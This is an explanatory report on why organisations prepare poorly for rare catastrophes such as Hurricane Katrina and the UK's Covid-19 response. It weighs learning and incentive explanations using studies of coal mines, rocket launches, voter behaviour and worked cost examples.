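# Why Organisations Struggle to Prepare for Rare Catastrophes, and What This Means for Governing Dangerous Technology

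## What a rare catastrophe is and how organisations prepare for danger

A rare catastrophe is an event that causes very large losses and has happened so rarely, if ever, that nobody can estimate its frequency from past records. Examples include the meltdown of a reactor core and a flood that submerges a city. Emergency services, health ministries, nuclear regulators, space agencies and, more recently, the bodies that oversee advanced AI all have to guard against such events. They prepare mostly by basing rules, budgets and drills on past events. This works well for house fires and winter floods but often fails for the rarest disasters, and sociologists, economists and engineers have disagreed for decades about why.

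New Orleans is a familiar case. The economists Kousky and Zeckhauser record that on 31 August 2005, two days after Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana, about 80% of the city was under water, largely because levees had failed. More than a thousand people died and up to a million had to leave their homes.

Britain's failure in 2020 is more puzzling, because it followed years of planning. In 2019 many people at home and abroad believed that the United Kingdom was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19 (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the country had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, said in her statement on the report that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had long planned for influenza, but Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus.

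Some writers reserve the word "catastrophe" for even larger events. The American judge Richard Posner, whose 2004 book on the subject prompted Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, limited it to events that threaten all or a very large part of the world's population. The wider sense is more useful for studying organisations, because the flooding of a whole city is already far beyond what most agencies have dealt with.

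### How experience becomes routine

A routine is a rule, procedure, budget or habit in which an organisation keeps the lessons it drew from past events. The idea comes from behavioural studies of organisations, which *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) brings together. The paper's list of routines also includes technologies, professional codes and shared beliefs about how things work. Routines outlast the people who made them, so a new recruit can follow a call list drawn up after a flood she never saw. People who follow routines mostly match a procedure to a type of situation rather than working out the consequences of each choice afresh.

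Organisations leave much of their experience unrecorded because writing it down costs money, and managers sometimes declare an outcome an exception that sets no precedent. Old, unused knowledge is hard to retrieve even when it is on file. Levitt and March observe that staff most easily recall the routines they have used often or recently, and those that belong to their normal channels of responsibility.

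In an invented example, a river district's emergency agency has handled 200 ordinary floods in forty years. The levee, the earth bank that keeps the river out of the main town, held every time. The agency is good at its work. The table divides what the agency has into what those floods have tested and what they have not.

| | Tested by 200 floods | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | River levels at which staff close roads and send warnings; the order in which they call people in | Who may order the whole town to leave, on what sign, and by which roads |
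| Skills | Laying sandbags, handling small boats, keeping a shelter open for two nights | Searching thousands of flooded houses with the power off and the agency's own depot under water |
| Budgets | Overtime, fuel and pump hire for about five floods a year | Housing for thousands of people for months; money to rebuild |

The agency may well have a written evacuation plan in the untested column. But it finds and corrects mistakes in its plans by responding to floods. After 200 of them, somebody has noticed that the call list had dead numbers on it and that the second pump would not fit the first pump's hose. The evacuation plan has not been tested, so nobody has had occasion to notice that both of its roads cross the same low bridge.

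Some lessons from the floods would still help in a levee breach, such as sending clear radio messages and knowing which residents live alone, but others could do harm. Suppose the warning rule depends on a river gauge just downstream of the town. When the levee breaks, water flows out of the river into the streets and the gauge reading falls. In each of the 200 floods, a falling river meant the worst was over, so a duty officer following the procedure would begin to stand people down.

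Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who have taught crisis leadership at Harvard for more than twenty years, describe real agencies in similar terms. Weeks after Katrina, at an event covered by the Harvard News Office (2005), Howitt distinguished the storm from "everyday emergencies" because it posed so many unexpected problems. In his later talk *Catastrophic Disasters*, Howitt (2012) estimated that routine emergencies make up 98% or more of what response organisations do. This is a rough figure from a talk, not a count, but few people in the field would dispute its order of magnitude. He also pointed out that the usual tools of preparedness favour known dangers. Organisations assess recognised risks, plan for them, run exercises based on scenarios and review what went wrong last time. He still saw value in these tools, noting that preparations made after SARS and the bird flu scare helped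 a great deal when H1N1 influenza arrived.

### Frequency, probability and Knight's distinction

Frequency is the number of times an event has occurred divided by the exposure, which may be years, flights or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Probability is a judgement of how likely an event is, which people can make even where no frequency exists.

The invented district had 200 floods and no levee breaches in 40 years, so the frequency of floods is five a year and the frequency of breaches is zero. Nobody should take that zero for the probability of a breach. Suppose an ordinary flood costs the district £400,000 and a breach would cost £3 billion. Floods then cost £2 million in an average year, and a treasurer who multiplies cost by frequency will put the expected cost of breaches at zero. But if an engineer judges the chance of a breach to be 1 in 500 a year, the expected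 loss is £6 million a year, three times the loss from floods. If she judges it to be 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is £600,000 a year. The district can hardly tell from its record which judgement is better, because 40 years without a breach would be likely on both (about 92% likely on the higher figure and 99% on the lower).

A long record can also stop being a reliable guide to future risk. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risk, gives an example in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology. According to historical statistics, driving is much more dangerous per mile than flying. Yet just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a reasonable person could believe that aviation had entered a new era in which those statistics no longer applied, and the flight restrictions of the time suggest that officials were unsure too.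 It had become doubtful whether anyone could use decades of safe flights to estimate the risk of flying in the next month.

The classic treatment of this difficulty is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, in which the economist Frank Knight (1921) separated three ways of reaching a probability. The first is to calculate it, as one can for the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. The second is to count past cases. The chance that a building will burn cannot be calculated from first principles, so one has to count fires among similar buildings. Knight called the third an estimate. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can weigh everything he knows, but he has no set of similar cases against which to check his answer.

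Knight called uncertainty that people can measure "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. They usually cannot measure it, he wrote, because the situation is so nearly unique that they cannot group it with others like it. Grouping makes risk manageable. An insurer of ten thousand houses does not know which will burn, but it can predict roughly how many will and treat the fires as a running cost. The district treasurer does the same with floods, although no one can do this for a single levee.

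Knight insisted that people in business do judge probabilities in unique cases, and that they also form a view of how far to trust their own judgement. People who cite his distinction often wrongly take it to mean that nothing sensible can be said about unmeasurable dangers. He also thought that its categories shade into one another, with hardly any real case at either extreme.

Knight also argued that for someone facing a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He added that an intelligent person would rarely treat a case as isolated, because gains and losses tend to even out over a lifetime of decisions, except when a decision puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. A town behind a levee is roughly in that position. Even if its people knew that the chance of a flood was exactly 1 in 500, they could not rely on losses averaging out as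 an insurer can, because in any given year the town will either stay dry or be ruined.

### Three kinds of danger

It helps to sort dangers by the record that stands behind them.

- **Frequent events**, such as house fires and ordinary floods, have happened so often that their frequency is a fair guide to their probability.
- **Rare events with some record**, such as levee breaches, core meltdowns and severe pandemics, have left a handful of cases that differ from one another in ways that may matter.
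- **Events with no precedent** have left no cases at all. A disaster in a kind of machine that nobody has run before is an example, and any probability attached to it is an estimate in Knight's sense.

Rare catastrophes come from the last two groups. The borders between groups are less firm than the list suggests, partly because an event's group depends on whose record one consults. Howitt calls novelty subjective because an event can be new to responders in one place and familiar elsewhere. The invented agency has never had a levee breach, but engineers in other districts have, and it could borrow their figures. Someone would then face Knight's problem of grouping again, and have to decide whether those levees, with their different soils and maintenance, are enough like the agency's own.

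A familiar danger can also take an unfamiliar form. In his account of Howitt and Leonard's work for the Harvard Kennedy School, Tom LoBianco describes the three sources of novelty they recognise. The first is scale, as in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, which exceeded what agencies that fight thousands of wildfires a year had prepared for. The second is an event that is itself new, such as Covid-19, which health officials at first mistook for a more familiar kind of outbreak. The third is a combination of events, such as the earthquake and tsunami that together set off the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Japan had a long history of earthquakes and tsunamis, but no record of both occurring with a nuclear accident.

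*Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) describes two ways researchers approach rare events. Some treat them as probabilities, usually calculated from frequencies, while others treat each one as a singular occasion on which people have to make sense of what has happened. Much of the disagreement about whether organisations can learn from disasters comes from this difference, because a single case is nearly useless for calculating a rate but may still show an engineer exactly how a levee fails.

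### Near misses, backups, horizons and jurisdictions

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. One night in the invented district, water starts bubbling up through the soil behind the levee. A crew rings the spot with sandbags, and the river drops before the levee can give way. The people who write the report decide whether the agency records this as a warning or a success.

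Redundancy means having backup parts, people or agencies, so that one can fail without the whole system failing. Examples include a second pump and a neighbouring district's rescue team on call.

The planning horizon is the period ahead that a decision-maker has reason to care about. If a mayor has three years left in office, the chance of a 1-in-500-year levee breach in that time is about 0.6%, but the city would have to pay for a stronger levee now. Hallett acknowledges how this affects ministers, who must pay to prepare for an event that may never come when they already have other problems to deal with.

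Jurisdictions overlap when several bodies have authority over the same danger, with no settled rule about who decides. If the agency, the river authority that owns the levee and the regional governor can each order an evacuation, each may wait for the others to act. Large disasters involve many bodies. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to LoBianco, about 50 federal agencies had to work with governors and local officials in five states, though a national incident commander was in charge of the response.

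Over-organisation means having so many layers, bodies and procedures that information and decisions slow down or get lost between them. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report, Hallett described Britain's emergency planning structures as "labyrinthine in their complexity", which is a fair picture of over-organisation. The term is only descriptive here, and whether fewer bodies would have done better is a separate and harder question.

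### The question and four explanations

Organisations that cope well with ordinary danger often fail to prepare for rare catastrophes. This report is about why that happens and what those who govern hazardous technologies can do about it. Scholars have offered four main explanations for the failure.

- **Learning.** People build and correct routines through repeated events, and rare catastrophes do not repeat often enough to teach them.
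- **Incentives.** Those who would have to pay for preparation have short planning horizons and gain little from a disaster that does not happen.
- **Unavoidable system accidents.** In some complex and fast-moving systems, according to the sociologist Charles Perrow, small failures will sooner or later combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and he called the resulting disasters normal accidents.
- **Reliability as an achievement.** Some organisations run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would suggest, and researchers who study these high reliability organisations trace the difference to how their members organise and carry out the work.

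## The view that organisations learn only from what happens often

Organisations can learn well when they do the same thing many times. Researchers found in the 1930s, and again during the Second World War, that the labour cost of an airframe (the body of an aircraft) fell steadily as a manufacturer built more of them. Levitt and March give the relation as C_n = C_1 × n^(−a), where C_1 is the labour cost of the first airframe, C_n is the cost of the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of the total number built cuts the cost by about a fifth, and the hundredth airframe costs less than a quarter as much as the first. The formula gives no improvement when n is 1, and an organisation that has met a danger once or never is at that end of the curve.

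According to the learning explanation, organisations struggle to prepare for rare catastrophes mostly because they learn only from what happens often. They correct their routines by watching results. People become more likely to use a routine when it is associated with meeting a target, and less likely when it is associated with missing one. Levitt and March add that organisations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. Success through luck can therefore reinforce a routine as much as success through skill.

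### How success teaches the wrong lesson

Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people are convinced they have learned from experience but are wrong about which actions produced which results. This happens easily when results hardly depend on what anyone does. Suppose a port has never had a large fire, and its safety director starts a poster campaign. No fire follows, and none would have followed without the posters. The director counts the year as a success and renews the campaign, and the port cuts sprinklers for the chemical warehouse from its budget because the posters seem to be working. After ten years without a fire, the port is committed to a measure it chose more or less by chance, and it has no results from sprinklers for comparison.

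When a disaster is rare, nearly every year is like this. The port may well have promoted the director too. Levitt and March observe that promoting managers for their results leads senior executives to overestimate how much they can control the risks their organisations face.

Practice creates the competency trap. In the river district of the earlier example, crews lay sandbags in every flood and get better at it. Their skill produces good results, so they choose sandbags again. One year they try a partial evacuation instead. It goes badly because nobody has done it before, and they return to sandbags. Evacuation might be the better procedure for a high river, but the crews never practise it enough to find out.

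Levitt and March think such a trap is less likely to last when the better procedure is much better, because people then notice the difference. This helps little with rare catastrophes. The advantage of a practised evacuation may be enormous, but people would not see it until there was a flood.

### A precaution that seems to buy nothing

The simplest case of this problem is deciding whether to keep paying for a precaution. Suppose a company stores flammable gas at a depot, which it can shut for a week each year to inspect the safety valves, at a cost of £200,000. If it skips the inspection, the chance of an explosion that year is 1 in 200, and an explosion would cost £200 million. Suppose also that the inspection removes the danger completely. Skipping it then carries an expected loss of £1 million a year, five times what the company saves.

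A new manager skips the inspection for ten years. The chance of no explosion in that time is 0.995 to the power of ten, or about 95%, so the books will very probably show a saving of £2 million and no losses.

Every entry in those books is true. The manager has also used a respectable method, which is to try something, add up the results and carry on if they are good. The method works for choosing a pump supplier, and it would work here for someone who could watch the depot for many thousands of years. But it cannot give the right answer over ten years when the true risk of an explosion is 1 in 200 a year. If there is no explosion in that time, the estimated risk is zero, and if there is at least one, the estimate is 1 in 10 or worse, which is at least twenty times too high.

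As with the levee, ten quiet years barely help anyone tell a risk of 1 in 200 a year from one of 1 in 20,000. The manager's mistake is to treat those years as strong evidence of safety, and the accounts encourage this because they show the £2 million but not the risk he ran. Even if the company kept skipping the inspection, it would take about 138 years for an explosion to become more likely than not.

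Laboratory experiments suggest that individuals have a similar habit. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses a task called the disaster problem, in which a risky option occasionally produces a loss of 10. It proposes that people choose whatever worked best in the most similar moments of their past. In one worked case, a player who has just seen a loss may have fewer than five similar moments to draw on, and is likely to give the rare loss too little weight. After a stretch without losses, the player has about 44, and the error is less likely. Forty-four rounds is a usable sample in a game where losses recur, but the depot would have a four in five chance of going 44 years without an explosion.

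The company could learn more by studying the records of other depots. If 100 similar depots all skipped their inspections for ten years, about five explosions would be expected among them, so their combined records would show roughly the true rate. But Levitt and March warn that organisations tend to overrate experience they have pooled. If the depots share a design, or copied their procedures from one another, their records are not independent and may partly repeat what each depot already believed. If a danger has never occurred anywhere, there are no records of it to pool.

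### Making more of a single event

Organisations still have to make decisions after one accident, or none. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two broad strategies for drawing lessons from so little history. Organisations can experience an event more richly, and they can simulate experience they have not had.

After one explosion at a sister depot, for example, the company can learn much more than what caused the ignition. It can ask the operator, the fire crew and the accountant what each of them saw, and it can study decisions unrelated to the explosion that show how the depot really ran. One event can therefore supply many observations, although they all come from the same depot on the same day.

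Organisations simulate experience using near-histories and hypothetical histories. A near-history is an account of a near miss, such as a night when a valve stuck and the pressure dropped by itself. A hypothetical history is an account of what would have happened if the pressure had kept rising. Aviation and nuclear power have searched for accident precursors such as near misses for a relatively long time, while hospitals and blood banks started later, according to a chapter from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Experiments have since shown that people can take a near miss as reassurance.

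Levitt and March see a practical advantage in these imagined events. After a real disaster, people fight over who was responsible and who must pay, which distorts the lessons. Nobody faces a lawsuit over an explosion that did not happen, so people can discuss it more freely. However, part of the story is invented, and that part may be wrong.

All these methods have to produce a lesson that is correct and that people agree on, and the two aims can conflict. A company needs agreement because a rule is little use unless every shift follows it. After the night of the stuck valve, everyone at the depot might agree within a week that the night shift had been careless, and a new checklist would follow. An engineer who suspects that the valves corrode from the inside might need two years to prove it, while the purchasing department disputes her results. If valves stuck every month, the checklist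 would soon fail and the engineer would win the argument, but when they stick once in twenty years, the wrong explanation can last a whole career.

Levitt and March give reasons to expect organisations to accept the convenient explanation. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces. Supporters of a failed policy often conclude that the organisation did not pursue it hard enough. March and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they describe guarantees agreement, valid knowledge or even the organisation's survival.

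### Warnings that nobody acts on

Lack of experience may not be the whole problem. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) recounts how the British sociologist Barry Turner analysed 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years. He found that disasters develop over a long incubation period, during which warning signs build up and people fail to notice them or misread them. Sometimes this was because they held false assumptions, could not handle the information in a complicated situation, missed violations of ambiguous regulations, or were reluctant to fear the worst.

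The collapse of Barings, one of England's oldest merchant banks, shows what an incubation period can look like. In mid-1994 internal auditors found that Nick Leeson ran both the trading desk at the bank's Singapore futures business and the back office, which processed and recorded the trades. They recommended separating the roles. Several of the bank's most senior executives saw the report, but by February 1995 nobody had acted on it. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange sent two letters about a possible breach of its rules and the business's ability to meet its obligations. Barings in London kept sending money without knowing how Leeson was using it. His unauthorised trades lost about $1 billion, and the bank was bankrupt by the end of February.

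Turner's evidence does not quite establish Choo's conclusion that people can foresee organisational disasters, because Turner studied inquiry reports, and governments hold inquiries after things have gone wrong. A large bank receives many critical audits and letters from exchanges, and most are not followed by a disaster. To know how well warnings predict disasters, one would also need to count the warnings that no disaster followed. Turner does show that the information was often available beforehand, so more of it would not always have helped.

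In *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, William Starbuck (2009) examined how people respond after a rare event. They see many peculiarities and outside influences in it, so they can easily decide that it has no bearing on the rest of the organisation. The event also makes them uncertain. Some respond with wishful thinking or fall back on what they already believed, while others search for more data, act cautiously or play to an audience. Starbuck thought the content and strength of prior beliefs mattered most, since people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn. He thought organisations seldom learn effectively from rare events, but could gain a good deal by working at it.

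### Coal mines and rocket launches

Much of the argument so far rests on theory and individual cases. Peter Madsen, of Brigham Young University (BYU), tested it on a large body of records in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), which covers fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to BYU, his sample contained 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents. He found that:

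- after a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years, then rose again, and was back to normal after about five years;
- after a minor accident, the chance of a fatal one at the same mine was 7% lower for a year, and then that effect disappeared;
- a fatal accident at one mine lowered the chance of one at any other American mine by about 2.5 to 3%. This effect grew after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation, before it tapered off.

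Madsen put the rate for any given mine at one fatal accident every 250 years, close to the figure in the depot example. If a mine started at that average, its yearly risk would fall from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 1,700 after an accident, and would be back at 1 in 250 about five years later. On average, the mine would spend only about 2% of its time at the reduced risk.

His data could not show why mines forget, but he suspected staff turnover, which ran at 37% a year. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, about a tenth of the workers present at the accident would remain five years later. The real share is probably higher, since recent recruits tend to leave first, but a mine would still lose many of the people who remembered the accident.

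The accidents in this study were rare at each mine but common across the industry, which had about 39 a year. Inspectors and engineers already knew how miners die. The study is therefore good evidence that organisations forget a familiar danger, but much weaker evidence about whether they could learn from an unprecedented event.

Madsen then studied rocket launches with Vinit Desai, of the University of Colorado Denver. *Failing to Learn?* (2010) compares what launch organisations learned from failures with what they learned from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches across nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year organisations retained 89% of what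 they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone after about six years, and almost nine-tenths of the knowledge from a success after two.

Desai illustrated the difference with two space shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and, as the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) recounts, damaged a booster rocket. The mission went well, and NASA did little to investigate. In early 2003 foam struck Columbia, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. NASA had filed the Atlantis flight under success. (The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of such a warning sign is the normalisation of deviance.)

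A serious problem with this line of research is that its usual statistical method can indicate learning where there was none. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder generated random records in which nobody learned anything. They applied the usual method, which predicts the next result from the running totals of past successes and failures. It produced a significant effect in about half of the 1,000 simulated records, whereas a sound test would do so in only about 5%.

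One reason is that if we group the attempts in any record by the number of earlier failures, every group except possibly the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because each failure closes a group. Within a group, failure therefore always seems to follow a build-up of successes. When the method fits a single line to the whole record, it offsets this pattern by estimating that each past failure lowered the risk.

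Bennett and Snyder list four examples of research that uses this kind of method, including the launch study but not the coal study. They did not reanalyse the launch data, and they say their result does not necessarily refute the earlier papers, whose controls may reduce the problem. But when they applied a sounder method to more than 111,000 American liver transplants, they found little sign of learning from failure. If anything, a death within a day of surgery was followed by a slightly higher chance of another at the same centre. The critique has since gained standing. In the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the prize committee says that, without such corrections, qualitative studies are more informative here.

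This makes the 89% and 34% figures hard to rely on. It also calls the learning explanation into question, because if transplant centres learn little from fairly frequent failures, rarity cannot be the only reason organisations fail to learn from catastrophes.

### Preparing for the same disaster again

One objection to this view is that organisations sometimes change a great deal after a single disaster. Coal mines, for example, became much safer for a while. After the Columbia disaster, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes at NASA, according to strategy+business.

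Defenders of the learning explanation can accept this and reply that organisations then prepare for a repeat of the same disaster. Choularton (2001), who studied the oil and aviation industries, argues that organisations do learn from disasters, but often superficially, and that they find the more fundamental lessons difficult. After Columbia, the specific lesson that foam can break a wing was much easier to write into a procedure than the more general lesson that a safe landing does not prove a flight was safe.

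Britain's planning for influenza before Covid-19 fits the reply, and so does American intelligence in the summer of 2001, when the agencies were alert mostly to attacks like the ones they knew. According to Choo, officials generally believed that the next terrorist attack would probably come overseas, partly because of earlier events and intelligence. FBI agents investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole in Yemen had to leave the country because their superiors feared an attack there. In July, an agent in Phoenix warned colleagues that Bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools.

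The reply can be overstated, because lessons can carry over when the next event is similar enough. Howitt gives the example of preparations for SARS and bird flu that later helped against H1N1. Much depends on how general a lesson the organisation drew, and a single case gives it little to generalise from. In *Learning From Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that airlines learned more when their past errors had varied causes. The variety pushed them to search more deeply and made it harder to stop at blaming the pilot. The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, and Bennett and Snyder include this study too among those whose method needs caution. Still, the finding makes sense, because an organisation that has had only one disaster has nothing to compare it with.

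## The view that short horizons and political rewards prevent preparation

Officials knew well before Hurricane Katrina that New Orleans could flood. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) recounts that in 2001 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ranked a hurricane there among the three most likely catastrophes facing the United States, along with an earthquake in San Francisco and a terrorist attack on New York. The city's newspaper ran a special edition on the danger in June 2002. The Army Corps of Engineers, which designed the levees, had put the chance of a disastrous flood at almost 1 in 300 a year. As in many of the disasters that Turner studied, the information was available beforehand. According to the incentive explanation, those who could have acted on it had little to gain.

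### Posner on Katrina

Richard Posner made this case in *Our Incompetent Government*, published in The New Republic in 2005. He agreed that individuals at every level of government had blundered, but he thought blaming them would fix little. Few politicians expect to spend thirty years in office, so they have little reason to support a measure whose benefits arrive over that time. Appointed officials move between government and private business, and one who spends two years in a job gets no reward for preparing for something decades away. Members of Congress, journalists and White House staff also press these officials about current crises.

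Posner also thought that people find it hard to think in probabilities, as opposed to frequencies, and often treat a small probability as zero. The government therefore prepares for ordinary hurricanes but not for Category 5 storms, the strongest class. This part of his argument is hard to tell apart from the learning explanation, but the rest would apply even to an official who knew the exact chance of a flood.

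Suppose the chance of a flood is 1 in 300 a year. Over thirty years the chance is about 9.5%, which is why Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, could call the probability high. Over a two-year posting it is only 0.7%. Fifteen officials could hold the post over those thirty years, each reasonably expecting to leave before any flood, although the city would have a nearly 10% chance of flooding during that time. Posner (2011), in *The Japanese Catastrophe*, applied the same reasoning to the tsunami that struck Japan that year. If such a disaster has a 1% chance each year, a politician who looks five years ahead sees a chance of about 5%. Posner added that he did not know enough about Japanese politics to say whether short horizons had been a factor.

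Short horizons best explain failures to prepare when the costs come now and the benefits come later, as with a levee. An annual evacuation drill has costs and benefits every year, so a short stay in office reduces both equally. Yet Posner's main complaint was that the government had not prepared even a workable emergency plan, with a named commander, stored supplies, backup communications and regular rehearsals. He thought such a plan would have been fairly cheap and politically harmless.

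Officials' limited attention better explains the missing plan. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, Posner argued that officials have so much to deal with that they probably ignore any risk below a high threshold. Some of this neglect is reasonable. *Getting around to disaster prevention*, in Maclean's, quotes him as saying that the world could not address every risk of disaster without bankrupting itself "many times over".

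Posner gives no figures on how long officials stayed in their posts, or on whether those who stayed longer prepared better. The Corps of Engineers does not fit his argument well, because it is a permanent body. According to Irons, it had known since the early 1980s that the levees might breach. Yet an investigator for the state told Congress that the design of one of the levees that failed took too little account of the weak soil beneath it.

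### The New Orleans arithmetic

Whether better protection for the city was worth buying is a separate question. A 1998 study estimated that New Orleans could become safer if Louisiana spent $14 billion restoring its coast, whose wetlands and barrier islands partly shelter the city from storms. Posner supposed that a flood would do $200 billion of damage and that the work would cut the chance of such a flood over thirty years from 9% to 3%. The expected benefit is then 6% of $200 billion, or $12 billion, so on his figures the plan was not worth its cost.

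The result is close, however, and depends on the assumptions. The table below assumes that the work would reduce the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000, or about the same 3% over thirty years. The last three columns show the expected damage avoided, for comparison with the $14 billion cost.

| Horizon | Fall in the chance of a flood | If a flood costs $100 billion | If it costs $200 billion | If it costs $400 billion |
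|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 points | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 30 years | 6.6 points | $6.6 billion | $13.1 billion | $26.3 billion |
| 50 years | 10.5 points | $10.5 billion | $21.0 billion | $42.0 billion |

If a flood would cost $200 billion, the expected savings from $14 billion of flood protection fall just short of its cost over thirty years but easily exceed it over fifty. To an official who looks only two years ahead, the protection would seem worthwhile only if a flood would cost about $3 trillion.

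These sums leave out interest. On the same assumptions, with a $200 billion flood, the work saves about $467 million a year in expected damage. If that saving began immediately and lasted indefinitely, it would be worth $15.6 billion today at an interest rate of 3%, but only $11.7 billion at 4%.

If the $200 billion covers only property, deaths would add to the loss. In 2001 the Houston Chronicle reported that a bad hurricane could strand 250,000 people in the city and kill one in ten of them. The economist Gary Becker, writing alongside Posner about Japan, valued a death there at about $3 million. At that value, 25,000 deaths would add $75 billion to the loss and raise the thirty-year benefit to about $18 billion. The roughly 1,000 deaths in the actual flood would have added only about $3 billion, too little to change the answer.

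The decision not to restore the coast is therefore weak evidence of bad incentives, since a careful official with a long horizon might also have refused. Posner accepted this, noting that the work would have taken thirty years and left the city exposed in the meantime. He also wrote, about Japan, that doing nothing can be the best course when the expected loss is low and prevention is expensive.

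### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters give politicians a reason to prepare for disasters. They used records from about 3,100 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For the three years before each election, they added up federal spending per person on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They then estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party, comparing each county with itself over time and controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

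When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The gain came from money paid directly to individuals. Voters showed no measurable response to relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, or to spending on preparedness.

Yet preparedness spending seems to have saved far more than it cost. They estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, while the extra spending was $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Counting later cycles as well, with interest at 4% a year and the protection wearing out at 6% a year, they estimated that each dollar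 saved about $15 in total. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. For the slightly longer period from 1985 to 2010, WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that preparedness made up 3% of federal disaster spending.

The estimated return is uncertain. Statistical error alone means it could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent in a single cycle. The estimate is also an average across projects the government chose to fund, so an additional project may return less.

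A bigger limitation here is that the study mostly covers recurring disasters. In 95% of its county records, at least one event in the previous three years had done $50,000 or more of damage. If voters give no credit for preparing for familiar storms, they are unlikely to give more for preparing for something nobody remembers, but Healy and Malhotra did not test this. Their evidence also suggests that politicians can neglect even common dangers.

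The results do not show that voters are short-sighted in the usual sense, either. Short-sighted voters should respond most to money spent just before an election, but these voters responded about as much to money spent over three years. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters do not value prevention. In its large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded candidates more for it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. They also cite evidence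 that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

Both findings can be true, because a survey question about prevention gives people the information they need to answer it, while voters in an election have to know that somebody strengthened the levee, who paid for it and what it achieved. Politicians win no more votes from spending that voters do not notice than from spending they do not want. But publicity could help only if the problem is that voters do not notice the spending.

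One programme suggests that preparation might win votes if it is publicised. In the late 1990s FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties might explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where the programme was later credited with limiting the damage. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, notes that the programme's defenders had little evaluation data to show that it worked.

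A disaster can make voters care about prevention for a while. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control after supporters reminded them of Katrina. Late that year, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall in concern was probably smaller.

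### Firms and other people's losses

Firms have similar problems even though they don't face elections. According to PreventionWeb's *Human error triggers rise in catastrophe cost*, Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal found that companies budget from experience instead of analysis, give too little weight to the future and procrastinate. Budgeting from experience misleads companies, as it misled the manager of the gas depot, because a few enormous events account for most of the losses from many types of catastrophe (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2011).

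Limited liability, which protects shareholders from losing more than they invested, can make it profitable for them to skip a worthwhile precaution even when they know the true risk. The depot's £200,000 inspection removes a 1 in 200 chance of a £200 million explosion. Suppose the company that owns the depot is worth only £30 million. An explosion would bankrupt it, and the neighbours, insurers or taxpayers would bear the other £170 million. The shareholders' expected loss from skipping the inspection is therefore £150,000 a year, which is less than the inspection costs.

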